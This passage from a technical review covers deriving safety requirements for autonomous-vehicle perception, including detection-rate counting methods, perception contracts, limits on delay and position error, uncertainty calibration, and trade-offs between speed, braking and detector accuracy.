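|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 72% | 65% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 77% | 65% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 74% | 63% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 71% | 60% |

The detector is the same in every column, but it looks about ten percentage points better when the tester counts rings. A lidar sees in all directions, so a ring includes people beside and behind the car. If the detector misses the pedestrian on the crosswalk but finds someone on the pavement behind the car, the ring still counts as a success, because the statement "there is a pedestrian in this ring" is true. Counting by ring would be more reasonable for a forward-facing camera on a car that only drives forwards.

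Badithela plots the resulting satisfaction probabilities as curves. They are highest for rings and lowest for single objects, with patches in between. The 2021 controller makes it possible to check this order by hand. Suppose a car at speed 6 is 22 cells from a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it, which leaves it just enough room to stop. It acts on labels at 22, 16, 11, 7, 4 and 2 metres. As before, "other obstacle" is good enough for every label except the last, which must be "pedestrian". Multiplying the measured rates gives these results:

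| Count by | Correct stop from speed 6 | Correct stop from speed 1, two cells away | False report of a pedestrian at 1–10 m where there are only other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 7.9% | 64% | 0.2% |
| Ring | 18% | 72% | 4.9% |
| Patch | 8.0% | 65% | 1.2% |

A ten-point difference in each frame more than doubles the fast car's probability of stopping correctly, because the controller needs six correct labels in a row. But rings lower the detector's score for avoiding false alarms, as the last column shows, because a phantom pedestrian anywhere in the ring counts as an error. Coarse labels therefore understate the problem of missed pedestrians and overstate the problem of needless stops.

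Using patches corrects the object-based count surprisingly little. Patches with any pedestrians within ten metres contained about two on average. If the detector missed each one independently 36% of the time, it would miss both in only 13% of cases, but it reported no pedestrian in about 35% of these patches. People who stand close together probably tend to be missed together, for example because the same object hides them, though some detections may have landed in a neighbouring patch. The object-based Markov chain multiplies the probabilities for different objects as if they were independent, so it would overestimate how much a second pedestrian raises the chance of detecting at least one.

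### PointPillars against the detector contract

The contract quotient for the crosswalk produced the requirement TP_ped ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d for distances from 1 to 10, with a floor of 0.6. PointPillars has a rate of 0.64 in this range, so it meets the requirement only beyond about d = 6.

The detector passes from d = 4.7 if the rate for rings is used, and from d = 5.9 if the rate for patches is used. A developer could therefore make an inadequate detector look acceptable over another metre or more by choosing coarser labels. A requirement has to specify the counting method as well as the minimum rate.

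This comparison, like the contract, only illustrates the method. The measured rate is an average over ten metres and all directions, so the rate for pedestrians in front of the car could be higher or lower. PointPillars is also an old design that uses only lidar.

Newer lidar detectors do better, although their published scores are hard to compare with the contract. *Semantic-Supervised Spatial-Temporal Fusion for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an average precision for pedestrians on nuScenes of 71.8% for the detector PointPillars, 79.9% for SECOND, and 84.4% for SECOND with the paper's new training method. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over the detection rates it reaches as its threshold changes. Since precision is never above 100%, a score of 84.4% implies that the detector can find at least roughly that share of pedestrians at some threshold, perhaps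 with many false alarms. Even if it found that share at every distance, it would meet the contract only beyond about d = 2.8.

A detector may also score well on the benchmark while making dangerous errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) evaluated several nuScenes detectors with a measure that penalizes dangerous position errors but tolerates oversized boxes and underestimated distances, which make a car more cautious. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, did well on the usual metrics but less well on this one.

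### Whether better scores mean fewer collisions

All of these metrics use recordings, where the detector's output cannot change the car's path. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores predict how well a car drives when it relies on the detector. They trained eight types of lidar detector, saved each halfway through training and at the end, and put the resulting 16 models into the same driving system in the CARLA simulator. They tested each model on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

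| Score computed from recordings | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading errors | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Shift in the planned path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The signs are omitted, so larger numbers mean better predictions. The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The two shifts are planner-centric metrics, which compare the path the planner chooses using the detector's output with the path it would choose using the true objects. They predicted collisions worst, although in principle they should capture exactly the errors that matter. One possible reason is that they average over all frames, while a collision may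 depend on a few.

When Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision by the inverse of each object's distance, its correlation with collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.955. This is the best evidence here that a relevance filter improves on counting every object equally. However, its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of their route.

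Sixteen models are too few to rank the metrics reliably. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.75 to 0.97, and for 0.77 from about 0.44 to 0.92. The uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because the models come in pairs of the same type. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner, and another might depend on different information. A strong correlation can show which of two detectors will probably lead to fewer crashes, but it doesn't show what score a detector needs to be safe enough.

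Evidence for planner-centric metrics also comes from human judgement. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) generated scenes in which their metric and the standard ones differed, and people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. Schreier and colleagues did not test that metric, so the two results don't directly conflict, but collisions are a better test of safety than human judgement.

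There is less recent evidence on collisions than on the metrics themselves. According to *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the developers of the object weights described above later found that filtering by criticality improved the planned paths. Standard scores may even be misleading in lane detection, where a study of four types of detector found a strong negative correlation between the usual scores and a measure based on driving. It concluded that some apparent improvements may have made driving worse. The study's abstract is also listed in the US National Science Foundation's entry for *Task-Relevant Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, the journal version of Badithela's study.

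### Filters that hide errors

A relevance filter makes a requirement easier to meet by removing errors from the count, so a mistake in the filter can make a dangerous detector look safe. *EPSM* (2025) points out that filters based on time to collision often consider only objects in the car's direction of travel. Such filters can overlook a vehicle approaching from behind. Because the object weights are based on constant speed, they understate the danger to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb.

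Filters also depend on the planner. Topan and colleagues acknowledge that their zone is complete only if the car reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more. The proposition labels depend on which distinctions the planner makes. If a new version of the planner treats cyclists differently from pedestrians, the tester has to add a proposition and count again. Five propositions give 32 possible labels and 1,024 matrix entries, many of which would be almost empty.

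Topan and colleagues make the filter depend on as little of the planner as possible. Their zone needs only a maximum reaction time and a minimum deceleration. An engineer can write these limits into the planner's requirements and then change the planner in every other respect. Badithela and colleagues make a similar case for their labels in the 2023 paper, arguing that the planner affects only the choice of metric and that a separate team can still design and test the detector.

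Leaving out the filter wouldn't avoid the problem either, because the nuScenes benchmark already ignores objects beyond 50 metres, whatever the car's speed. If its assumptions hold, a complete zone at least errs towards including too many objects.

This reply works better for zones than for weights or planner-centric scores, which have no comparable guarantee. It also doesn't account for how long an error lasts, because zones are applied one frame at a time. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* shows a tracker reporting a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A frame-by-frame count records this as 39 false alarms, just as it would 39 brief ones that a planner might ignore.

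The filter's inputs can also be wrong. For a missed object, the tester can take the position and speed from the human labels. Using the detector's estimates instead would be a serious mistake. In the Tempe crash, the system usually predicted that the woman would stand still or stay in the next lane, so a filter based on its predictions would have classed her as irrelevant until shortly before the impact. A phantom has no true speed, so the tester has to use the detector's estimate, and an error in that estimate can move the phantom out of the zone. Topan and colleagues suggest averaging over the possible states when the estimate is uncertain.

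Filtering also discards evidence about the detector. A pedestrian in a dark coat on a distant pavement is in no danger, but a detector that misses that pedestrian in every frame may also miss someone dressed alike on a crosswalk. The fewer objects a filter keeps, the longer it takes to measure a low miss rate. Of the 23,500 labelled pedestrians in the PointPillars study, only 2,907 were within ten metres, and even fewer could have been in the car's path. Developers can apply the requirement to the filtered count and also examine every miss outside it for patterns that could recur where a miss would be dangerous.

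## Requirements on position error, delay and uncertainty

A detector can find every pedestrian and still cause a collision. It may report them in the wrong place, as the camera-only system did in simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, and a limit on misses doesn't prevent this. The detector also needs limits on position error and on how old its reports may be when the planner uses them. If it outputs an uncertainty estimate, that estimate needs a requirement too.

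### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies, for every true situation, which outputs of the perception system are acceptable. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it with three functions. In the true state x and conditions e, such as fog, the perception system outputs h(x, e). The controller responds to an output y with the command g(y), and a command u takes the vehicle from x to the next state f(x, u). R is a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if perception is perfect. The contract M assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state and has to meet two conditions:

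- **Conformance:** h(x, e) is in M(x) for every x in R and all the conditions e under consideration.
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(y)) is in R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Conformance means that M includes every output the perception system produces, and correctness means that no output in M(x) takes the vehicle out of R. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there. Unlike the detector contract obtained from a quotient, M is not a pair of assumptions and guarantees, and it contains no probabilities.

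Lane keeping in one dimension shows how such a contract produces limits on error. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. Let x be the distance of its centre from the middle of the lane, positive to the right, so that R runs from −0.8 to 0.8. At every step the controller moves the car back by half the measured offset y, while wind or a bend shifts it by some amount w of up to 0.1 metres:

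x′ = x − 0.5y + w.

x′ stays within R for every possible w only if x − 0.5y is between −0.7 and 0.7. The most permissive correct contract is therefore M(x) = [2x − 1.4, 2x + 1.4].

| True offset x (m) | Acceptable readings y (m) | Acceptable error y − x (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | −1.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 to 2.2 | −1.0 to 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 | −0.6 to 2.2 |

When the car is at the right-hand edge, the reading must be at least 0.2 metres right of centre. An overestimate of 2.2 metres is acceptable there, because it only makes the car steer back harder. A single symmetric limit for the whole lane would have to be 0.6 metres, less than half the error that is tolerable in the middle. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that the tolerable error also depends on heading, and is larger when the car is aligned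 with the road than when it is pointing out of its lane.

These limits also depend on the controller. If it corrected only a quarter of the measured offset at each step, the symmetric limit would fall to 0.4 metres, because its weaker correction away from the edge would be less able to counteract the wind.

The definition also fits the crosswalk if a miss counts as a reported distance of infinity. A car at 50 km/h needs 23 metres to react and stop, and it travels 1.4 metres between frames at ten frames per second. Suppose it commits to stopping as soon as a report places the pedestrian within 25 metres. The last frame early enough for it to stop in time comes when the pedestrian is between 23 and 24.4 metres away. In that frame, the detector may overstate the distance by up to 0.6 metres if the pedestrian is at 24.4 metres, and by up to 2 metres if the pedestrian is at 23. In earlier frames,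 any error is acceptable, including a miss.

However, a miss in that last frame is never acceptable, so a detector that finds 66% of pedestrians per scan cannot conform. A detector must conform every time, so perception contracts suit errors with a known maximum better than random misses. An engineer can allow for misses by treating the detector and its tracker together as h, so that the contract covers their combined output over several frames.

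### Proving correctness and testing conformance

Automated logic tools can prove correctness because it concerns the controller and a model of the vehicle. Developers can't prove conformance, as Astorga and colleagues explain, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. They have to test it on recorded or synthetic images instead.

Astorga and colleagues use a program to find a suitable contract. A decision-tree learner proposes a formula that covers recorded pairs of true and estimated states, and a verification program checks whether every other pair that the formula allows would also keep the vehicle safe. If it finds an unsafe pair, the learner uses that counterexample to propose a new formula. The researchers applied this method to an electric vehicle that tracks its lane and to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. The method proves that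 the controller keeps the vehicle safe if the state estimates satisfy the contract, but it remains a conjecture that the neural network's estimates always do.

Testing perception against a contract is stricter than checking whether the vehicle stays safe. A poor estimate may do no harm on a dry road, but it still violates the contract if it would take the car out of its lane on a wet road.

Engineers can also write the limits by hand. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta did this for a car on a three-lane motorway in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, using ordinary contracts with assumptions and guarantees. Their controller subtracts 2 metres from every reported distance before deciding whether to brake, so perception may place another vehicle up to 2 metres too far away. A model checker confirmed that the component contracts together rule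 out a collision with a vehicle ahead. The direction of the error is easy to get wrong. The printed formula limits how much too near a vehicle may appear, an error that is harmless here, but the simulator version rejects reports more than 2 metres too far away.

They then checked the contracts in 288 CARLA runs with InterFuser, a publicly available driving system. There were 62 crashes, and perception broke its contract in the moments before 58 of them. The controller broke its own contract before 52, so perception was rarely the only failure. Perception broke its contract at some point in 169 runs, so at least 107 runs included a violation but no crash. Staying within the limit is enough for safety in the model, but exceeding it often does not lead to a crash.

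### Correcting perception on the road

A moving car has no access to its true state x, so it cannot look up M(x). Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract. For an output y, the preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of all true states in which the contract allows y. The controller acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If perception reports a vehicle 30 metres ahead, and the contract allows that output for true distances from 24 to 33 metres, the car drives as if the distance were 24 metres.

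The theorem guarantees that the corrected car stays in R if two conditions hold. The perception system has to conform to the contract, and a risk score has to rank the states so that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky one. Distance to the vehicle ahead can be ranked this way, since braking that is hard enough at 24 metres is also hard enough at 33. Position in the lane-keeping example can't, because a car at the right-hand edge must move left and a car at the left-hand edge must move right, so no command is safe for both. The theorem therefore applies to keeping a distance, but not to steering over the full width of a lane.

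In practice, they estimate the preimage from data with a Bayesian neural network. The network's weights are random, so repeated runs on one reading produce a spread of possible true states. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and readings from three hours of simulated driving.

The test in CARLA combined three tracks, six weather settings and three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. The car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane, using the object detector YOLOv8n and the lane detector LaneNet.

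| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks with correction | 42 |

Without correction, the car was safe only in clear weather and failed in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. With correction, it was safe in 33 of these (73%). Those runs took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe simply by driving very slowly.

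Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to non-conformance, because in each of them the true state was at some point outside the estimated preimage. But on separate test data the true state was outside the preimage for about one reading in eleven, so the same thing probably happened in many of the successful runs. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with the simplest steering controller, 12 with another, and only six with the third, so a preimage that is good enough for one controller may not be good enough for another.

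### Following another vehicle with late and noisy measurements

Sharf, Besselink and Johansson (2021), in *Verifying Compositional Refinement of Assume/Guarantee Contracts using Linear Programming*, place explicit limits on delay and noise. A car follows another on a single-lane road and has to stay at least two seconds behind it:

p_l − p_f − 2v_f ≥ 0,

where p_l is the leader's position, and p_f and v_f are the follower's position and speed. The perception system measures the leader's position and speed. Its contract allows a delay of up to τ, a position error of up to δ_p and a speed error of up to δ_v.

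The controller uses the leader's measured position p_m and guarantees p_m − p_f − 2v_f ≥ δ_p. The measured position is never more than δ_p ahead of the true one, so the true gap is at least 2v_f. This still holds when the measurement is delayed, because the leader never reverses and so is never behind where it was when measured. Delay is harmless only because the sensor measures the leader's position on the road and the follower knows its own position exactly. If the sensor measured the gap directly, an old reading would be too large whenever the gap had since shrunk.

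Delay matters for a different reason. The controller assumes that the measured speed changes by at most 5.1 m/s from one 0.3-second step to the next. If the leader can brake or accelerate at up to a = 9.8 m/s², the largest possible change is

0.3a + 2aτ + 2δ_v.

The first term is the real change in speed, and the other two come from delay and noise in the two measurements. With τ = 0.1 seconds, the first two terms add up to 4.9 m/s, which leaves δ_v ≤ 0.1 m/s. Sharf and colleagues don't report their noise limits, but this one follows from their constants, and a similar calculation gives a position error of at most about half a metre. Under the same inequality, halving the delay to 0.05 seconds would raise the permitted speed error from 0.1 to 0.59 m/s, so a developer might gain more by speeding up the sensor than by making it more accurate.

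All the conditions are linear inequalities, so a few linear programs can decide whether the contracts for perception and control together imply the contract for the car. The check is exact, so if it fails, some permitted behaviour breaks the two-second rule. The engineer still has to propose the limits, because the method tests a given division of the requirement and does not compute one.

Sharf and colleagues also simulated 100 drives of 90 seconds, in which the leader braked and accelerated as hard as it could and the follower always kept a safe distance. They drew the delays and errors from within the permitted limits, so these drives illustrate the proof but provide no evidence about real sensors. The model also doesn't limit how hard the follower can brake. If the follower approaches a stationary leader at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with barely two seconds' headway, the controller commands a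 deceleration of more than 17 m/s², nearly three times the 6 m/s² that the European regulation assumes.

### Quotients for rules over time

The contracts for vehicle following link one time step to the next, but they cannot say that something has to keep happening. GR(1) formulas, the kind of temporal logic that Narter and colleagues added to Pacti, can. They have the form

(start ∧ □ rule ∧ □◇ event) ⇒ (start′ ∧ □ rule′ ∧ □◇ goal′).

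The left-hand side describes the surroundings and the right-hand side describes the system. The combination □◇, or "always eventually", means that the event or goal keeps recurring. Rules can also refer to the next step, so they can link a command now to the speed one second later.

In the emergency-braking example, if the reported distance d to the obstacle is exact, the supervisor may command a speed of at most d − 1.5. If the reported distance can be up to e metres too long, the limit is d − 1.5 − e. Conversely, a supervisor that never commands more than d − 2.5 can tolerate reports up to one metre too long.

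In the same example, the supervisor treats the road as clear when the nearest obstacle is more than 15 metres away, and then tells the vehicle to keep moving. Between 15 and 20 metres, the supervisor may command a speed below 2 m/s, which the vehicle's contract does not allow in its moving mode. When Narter and colleagues composed the two contracts, Pacti added an assumption, found in neither contract, that the road may count as clear only if the obstacle is at least 20 metres away. In a real car, perception would judge whether the road is clear.

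Together, the two conditions permit no distance between 15 and 20 metres, but any real car approaching a stationary obstacle has to pass through that range, where the guarantees no longer hold. Lowering the vehicle's minimum command to 1.5 m/s would close the gap. The numbers are mostly illustrative, but a conflict of this kind would be hard to find by testing each component separately.

Pacti's answers can be stricter than necessary here, because the exact answer may not be a GR(1) formula. Suppose that fresh sensor reports keep arriving at unpredictable times, and the supervisor must be listening at infinitely many of those times. The exact requirement is that it listens all the time from some point on. GR(1) cannot express "from some point on", so Pacti requires the supervisor to listen from the beginning. Narter and colleagues found no unsound answers in tests on thousands of small random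 problems, but for the type of calculation that produces a quotient's guarantees, only 35% of the answers to non-trivial problems were exact.

### Limits of 0.40 seconds and 0.30 metres

Damera and colleagues also reversed the roles in their warehouse example, fixing the robot's controller and making perception the missing component. The quotient then requires that position data be at most 0.40 seconds old and that distances to a person be overestimated by at most 0.30 metres.

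The controller turns these limits into a safety margin. While the robot is under way, the reported gap between it and the person, in metres, has to be at least

0.40 + 0.30 + 0.04 + s + 1.5 × (age + time to the next command).

The first two terms are the required gap and the position error, and the 0.04 covers small tolerances. The term s is how far the robot may have moved since the measurement, and 1.5 m/s is an upper limit on how fast the nearest part of the person's body approaches. Damera and colleagues prove that this margin keeps the true gap to at least 0.40 metres as long as every term is within its limit. At the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s, with data 0.40 seconds old and 0.05 seconds to the next command, the margin is 1.64 metres. Delay accounts for 0.90 metres of that and position error for 0.30 metres.

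For a car the difference is much greater. At 50 km/h, a report that is 0.40 seconds old overstates the distance to a standing pedestrian by 5.6 metres. In the crosswalk contract, a delay of 0.04 seconds would use up all 0.6 metres of error allowed at a distance of 24.4 metres, unless the car's reaction time already included that delay. Limits on delay and position error therefore have to come from the same budget.

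For the test, Damera and colleagues had a language model write the part of the perception system that combines camera detections with lidar data to locate people. They ran it within the complete robot software in a simulator. In their standard set-up, the robot has 90 seconds to drive 12 metres to a dock while a worker crosses its route at 0.5 to 0.85 m/s, timed so that the two meet if the robot doesn't give way. The first live run failed because of a dropped lidar scan, which their preliminary tests had not covered. They added this case to the tests, and the model rewrote its code. The new version met the robot's requirement in all 30 live episodes, and its data were never more than 0.40 seconds old when the controller used them. A version written only for the robot's mission, without the quotient's limits, delivered older data when the system was overloaded, and the robot never reached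 the dock.

Thirty successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot fails in less than 9.5% of such episodes. A bigger reservation is that both limits come from the contract for the original perception system. They reflected that system's sensors and detector, and Damera and colleagues had designed the controller around them. The quotient only repeats them, so they are the limits this controller was built to tolerate. A different controller might keep the worker equally safe with older data or larger errors.

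### Requirements on stated uncertainty

Many perception systems report how uncertain they are, so that the planner can be more careful when they are likely to be wrong. This helps only if the stated uncertainty rises when the errors do. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, derive a requirement on that relationship from a requirement on the whole system:

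P(C(u) > c) < α.

Here C(u) is the cost of the path u that the car chooses. One of their costs is the negative of the shortest distance to any other road user, so with c = −2 the probability that the car comes within 2 metres of another road user must be below α.

They sort every situation by its type z, for example whether the nearest road user is close or far away, and by a label l that combines the module's stated uncertainty with whether its error is small or large. By the law of total probability, the requirement becomes

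Σ_z P(z) Σ_l P(l | z) · P(C(u) > c | l, z) < α.

P(z) describes the traffic, and the last factor describes how well the planner handles each combination of uncertainty and error. An engineer can estimate both and then solve for P(l | z), the only factor that depends on the module. The result is a quotient in the same sense as before, but it limits a probability distribution instead of individual behaviours.

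Suppose, with invented numbers, that a module predicts where a pedestrian near a crosswalk will walk, and that it makes a large error in 10% of cases. The car comes too close in 1% of cases when the error is small. When the error is large, it comes too close in 20% of cases if the module states low uncertainty, and in 5% if it states high uncertainty. Let s be the share of large errors that the module marks as uncertain. For α = 2%, the condition is

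0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × [s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%] < 2%,

which requires s > 60%. A module that never gave a warning could still meet the requirement, but only if it made large errors in fewer than about 5% of cases. Unnecessary warnings don't count against the module in this example, because the cost only measures distance. With a cost that also includes progress, they would.

Deglurkar and colleagues applied the method to recorded driving from nuScenes. Their module, Trajectron++, is a forecaster rather than a detector. It takes the past positions of other road users as given and predicts where they will go. For each scene they kept the forecast fixed, replaced the stated uncertainty with values from 0 to 1, and reran the planner for each value. One planner gives collisions more weight as uncertainty rises, and in their example scene it did take a more cautious path around the other road user. They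 then counted the high-cost results to get the planner's factor for each combination of distance, error and stated uncertainty.

In another design, the planner is supposed to rely less on the forecast and keep to its lane when uncertainty is high. The printed cost function doesn't do this consistently. It multiplies the collision cost by the uncertainty σ and divides the lane-keeping cost by 1 − σ, so with σ = 0 the planner would ignore collisions. Whether a stated uncertainty is useful or dangerous can therefore depend on the planner, which is why Deglurkar and colleagues derive the requirement from the whole system.

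The equation is exact, but every number in it comes from data, and Deglurkar and colleagues describe the resulting requirement as approximate. Replacing the stated uncertainty by hand may also bias the planner's factor. A real forecaster's uncertainty will probably be highest in the most difficult scenes, whereas the experiment assigns high uncertainty to easy and difficult scenes alike. The experiment could therefore underestimate how often a car gets too close when a real forecaster's uncertainty is high.

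Their other case study does include a detector, which looks for vehicles on a runway from an approaching aircraft and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker uses the scores to decide whether the vehicle exists. The requirement is on calibration, meaning how closely the confidence scores match the share of detections that are correct. A pedestrian detector with confidence scores could have the same kind of requirement.

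Deglurkar and colleagues also measure how much error a whole system can tolerate. They disturb the system's input by an amount ε, for instance by shifting the position of another road user, and collect all the disturbances for which the average cost stays below a threshold:

S = {ε : average of C(u) with disturbance ε < c}.

A larger set S means a more robust system, so the size of S can be used to compare planners that account for uncertainty with planners that don't. S resembles the safe set of Katz and colleagues, which contains the detectors with an acceptable probability of failure. If ε is a position error in metres, the edge of S is a limit on position error. But the average cost can stay low while a few scenes end in a collision, so a safety requirement would need to use the probability of a high cost instead of the average.

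## Trading detector accuracy against speed and braking

A detector requirement applies only to the planner it was derived for, so engineers can relax it by making the car drive more slowly, brake harder or react sooner. Driving faster raises the required detection rate, and above a certain speed no detector can meet the safety target.

### Speed and the required detection rate

The earlier braking example shows how quickly the requirement changes with speed. It assumes a detector range of 60 metres, ten frames a second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² and a limit of one complete miss in a million. The table repeats the frame-count calculation for other speeds, again assuming that misses in different frames are independent. The last column is for a car that waits for six detections before it brakes.

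| Speed | Distance to react and stop | Frames available | Required rate, one detection | Required rate, six detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 16 m | 39 | 30% | 50% |
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 26 | 41% | 67% |
| 60 km/h | 31 m | 17 | 56% | 84% |
| 70 km/h | 41 m | 9 | 78% | 99% |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 3 | 99% | Impossible |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 0 | Impossible | Impossible |

Higher speed reduces the number of frames because the car needs more distance to stop and covers the remaining distance in less time. At 86 km/h the car needs all 60 metres to stop, so no distance remains. At 100 km/h it would have to start reacting 18 metres before the pedestrian comes into view, so even a perfect detector would be too late.

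Slowing down is often easier than improving the detector. Driving the last 100 metres before a crosswalk at 50 km/h instead of 80 lowers the required detection rate from 99% to 41%. It adds 2.7 seconds to the trip, plus the time it takes to slow down and speed up again. At 80 km/h, braking harder, at 8 m/s², would also lower the required rate, to 82%, by leaving eight frames instead of three, but a wet road may not allow it.

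A small change in speed can determine whether a detector is good enough. With a range of only 40 metres, PointPillars falls short of the 68% needed at 50 km/h. At 45 km/h the requirement falls to 58%, which PointPillars just exceeds. But driving slower doesn't help if the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame.

### Fast and slow cars in the Markov chain

Badithela and colleagues varied the car's initial speed and top speed in their crosswalk model, each up to ten cells per step. With a pedestrian on the crosswalk, the probability of stopping correctly generally fell as either speed rose. A car with a top speed of 1 can stop in a single step, so only its last label matters. It stops correctly with probability 10/15, or 0.667, compared with 0.089 for a car that starts at speed 10.

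The one exception was at a top speed of 10, where a car that started at 10 did slightly better than one that started at 9 because of where the crosswalk happens to be in the model.

The top speed mattered little for cars that started slowly. From an initial speed of 1, every top speed of 3 or more gave practically the same result, because the car could reach a high speed only if the detector reported "nothing" several times in a row. In this model, limiting the car's initial speed therefore improves safety more than limiting its top speed.

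When there was no pedestrian, however, a car with a top speed of 1 was the most likely to break the rule against needless stops. If there is a trash can on the crosswalk, one false report of a pedestrian in the last step is enough to stop this car, which happens with probability 2/15. A faster car usually passes the crosswalk before a single wrong label can stop it. Slow driving thus makes the car more responsive to every report of a pedestrian, whether true or false.

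### Precision against recall

The choice of a detector's confidence threshold creates a similar conflict between misses and false alarms. Badithela and colleagues tested the effect on a car with a top speed of 5. They built a confusion matrix for each pair of precision p and detection rate r, dividing the misses equally between the two wrong labels and the false alarms equally between other objects and an empty crosswalk. When there is no pedestrian, the probability of a false report of one is then

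r × (1/p − 1) / 2.

High detection rates with low precision made the car more likely to stop both for a pedestrian and when nothing was there. High precision with a low detection rate had the opposite effect. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* concludes that maximizing either measure cannot satisfy all the rules. From a rerun with a top speed of 6, it also concludes that the right threshold depends on both the specification and the planner.

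The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a car at speed 1 that is two cells before the crosswalk, where the next label decides whether it stops. These are the results for three illustrative settings:

| Precision | Detection rate | Stops for a pedestrian | Drives on if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 97% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 70% |

None of these settings reaches 90% on both rules. To reach it, the detector would need a precision of at least 82% at a detection rate of 90%. If changing the threshold only moves the detector between the three rows, the developers need a better detector or a planner that combines several frames.

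The 82% figure also depends on how often pedestrians are present. The formula treats a pedestrian, another object and an empty crosswalk as equally common. If only one crosswalk in 100 had a pedestrian, a detector that finds 90% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm at 10% of the other crosswalks would still meet both 90% targets, but its precision would be only about 8%. A requirement should therefore limit the false alarm rate, which doesn't depend on this mix, and leave precision out.

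### Braking for nothing

A needless stop breaks a rule in the crosswalk model, but on a real road it can also cause a collision. In the motorway study by Oboril and colleagues, a severe rear-end collision required about a second of hard braking with another car close behind. One second of braking at 8 m/s² slows the car by 29 km/h, close to the 30 km/h speed difference above which they expect severe injuries.

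A limit on false alarms should therefore cover how long they last. At ten frames a second, a false alarm has to last about ten frames to be dangerous in this way. Isolated false alarms rarely last that long, but a tracker can keep reporting a nonexistent object for much longer.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several cases of "phantom braking" in cars with driver assistance. When it opened its investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y, it had received 354 complaints across an estimated 416,000 cars and no reports of crashes (NHTSA, *Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The investigation was still active more than two years later, when the agency asked Tesla for updated data (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02*, 2024).

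The figures for Honda are more serious. According to Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication for insurers, NHTSA had received 2,876 complaints about roughly 3 million vehicles, including the Accord and the CR-V, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to the problem. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* covers another 295,125 Hondas, with 475 separate reports, including three crashes. Eight people were injured.

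These records show that false braking can hurt people, but they don't provide a rate per hour. If each of the 3 million Hondas drove one hour a day for a year, the 47 crashes would amount to roughly one per 23 million hours. That is far rarer than the one severe collision per million hours in the motorway example, but many crashes probably never reach the agency. A human driver can also override a needless stop by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in a driverless car. The records also don't show whether the detector or some other part caused the braking.

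Developers can suppress false alarms by making the car wait before it brakes, as Uber did with its one-second delay in Tempe. In the braking example, that delay removes ten frames. At 50 km/h, this leaves 16 frames and raises the required detection rate from 41% to 58%. At 70 km/h, the car has only nine frames to begin with, so the delay makes the target unreachable.

### Accuracy against computing time

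Larger neural networks usually detect more objects but take longer to run. In the braking example, an extra 0.1 seconds of computing has the same effect as a slower reaction and leaves the car one fewer frame to detect the pedestrian, whatever its speed. At 50 km/h, the required detection rate per frame rises only from 41% to 42%. At 80 km/h, it rises from 99% to 99.9%, so to be as safe, the slower network can miss only a tenth as many pedestrians per frame.

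A slower network can still give the car more time if it detects objects from further away. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) makes this point about emergency braking, where the moment of first detection depends on the network's accuracy and threshold as well as on the computer. The extra range must be longer than the distance the car covers during the extra delay. At 80 km/h, a car covers 2.2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a network that is 0.1 seconds slower but detects pedestrians ten metres further away leaves 7.8 metres more for braking.

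*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and delay in one score. It compares each detection with where the object will be when the computer finishes, then calculates average precision as usual. The table shows the scores for two detectors on the same graphics processor, first with standard software and then with software optimized for speed.

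| Detector | Score without delay | Score with standard software | Score with optimized software |
|---|---|---|---|
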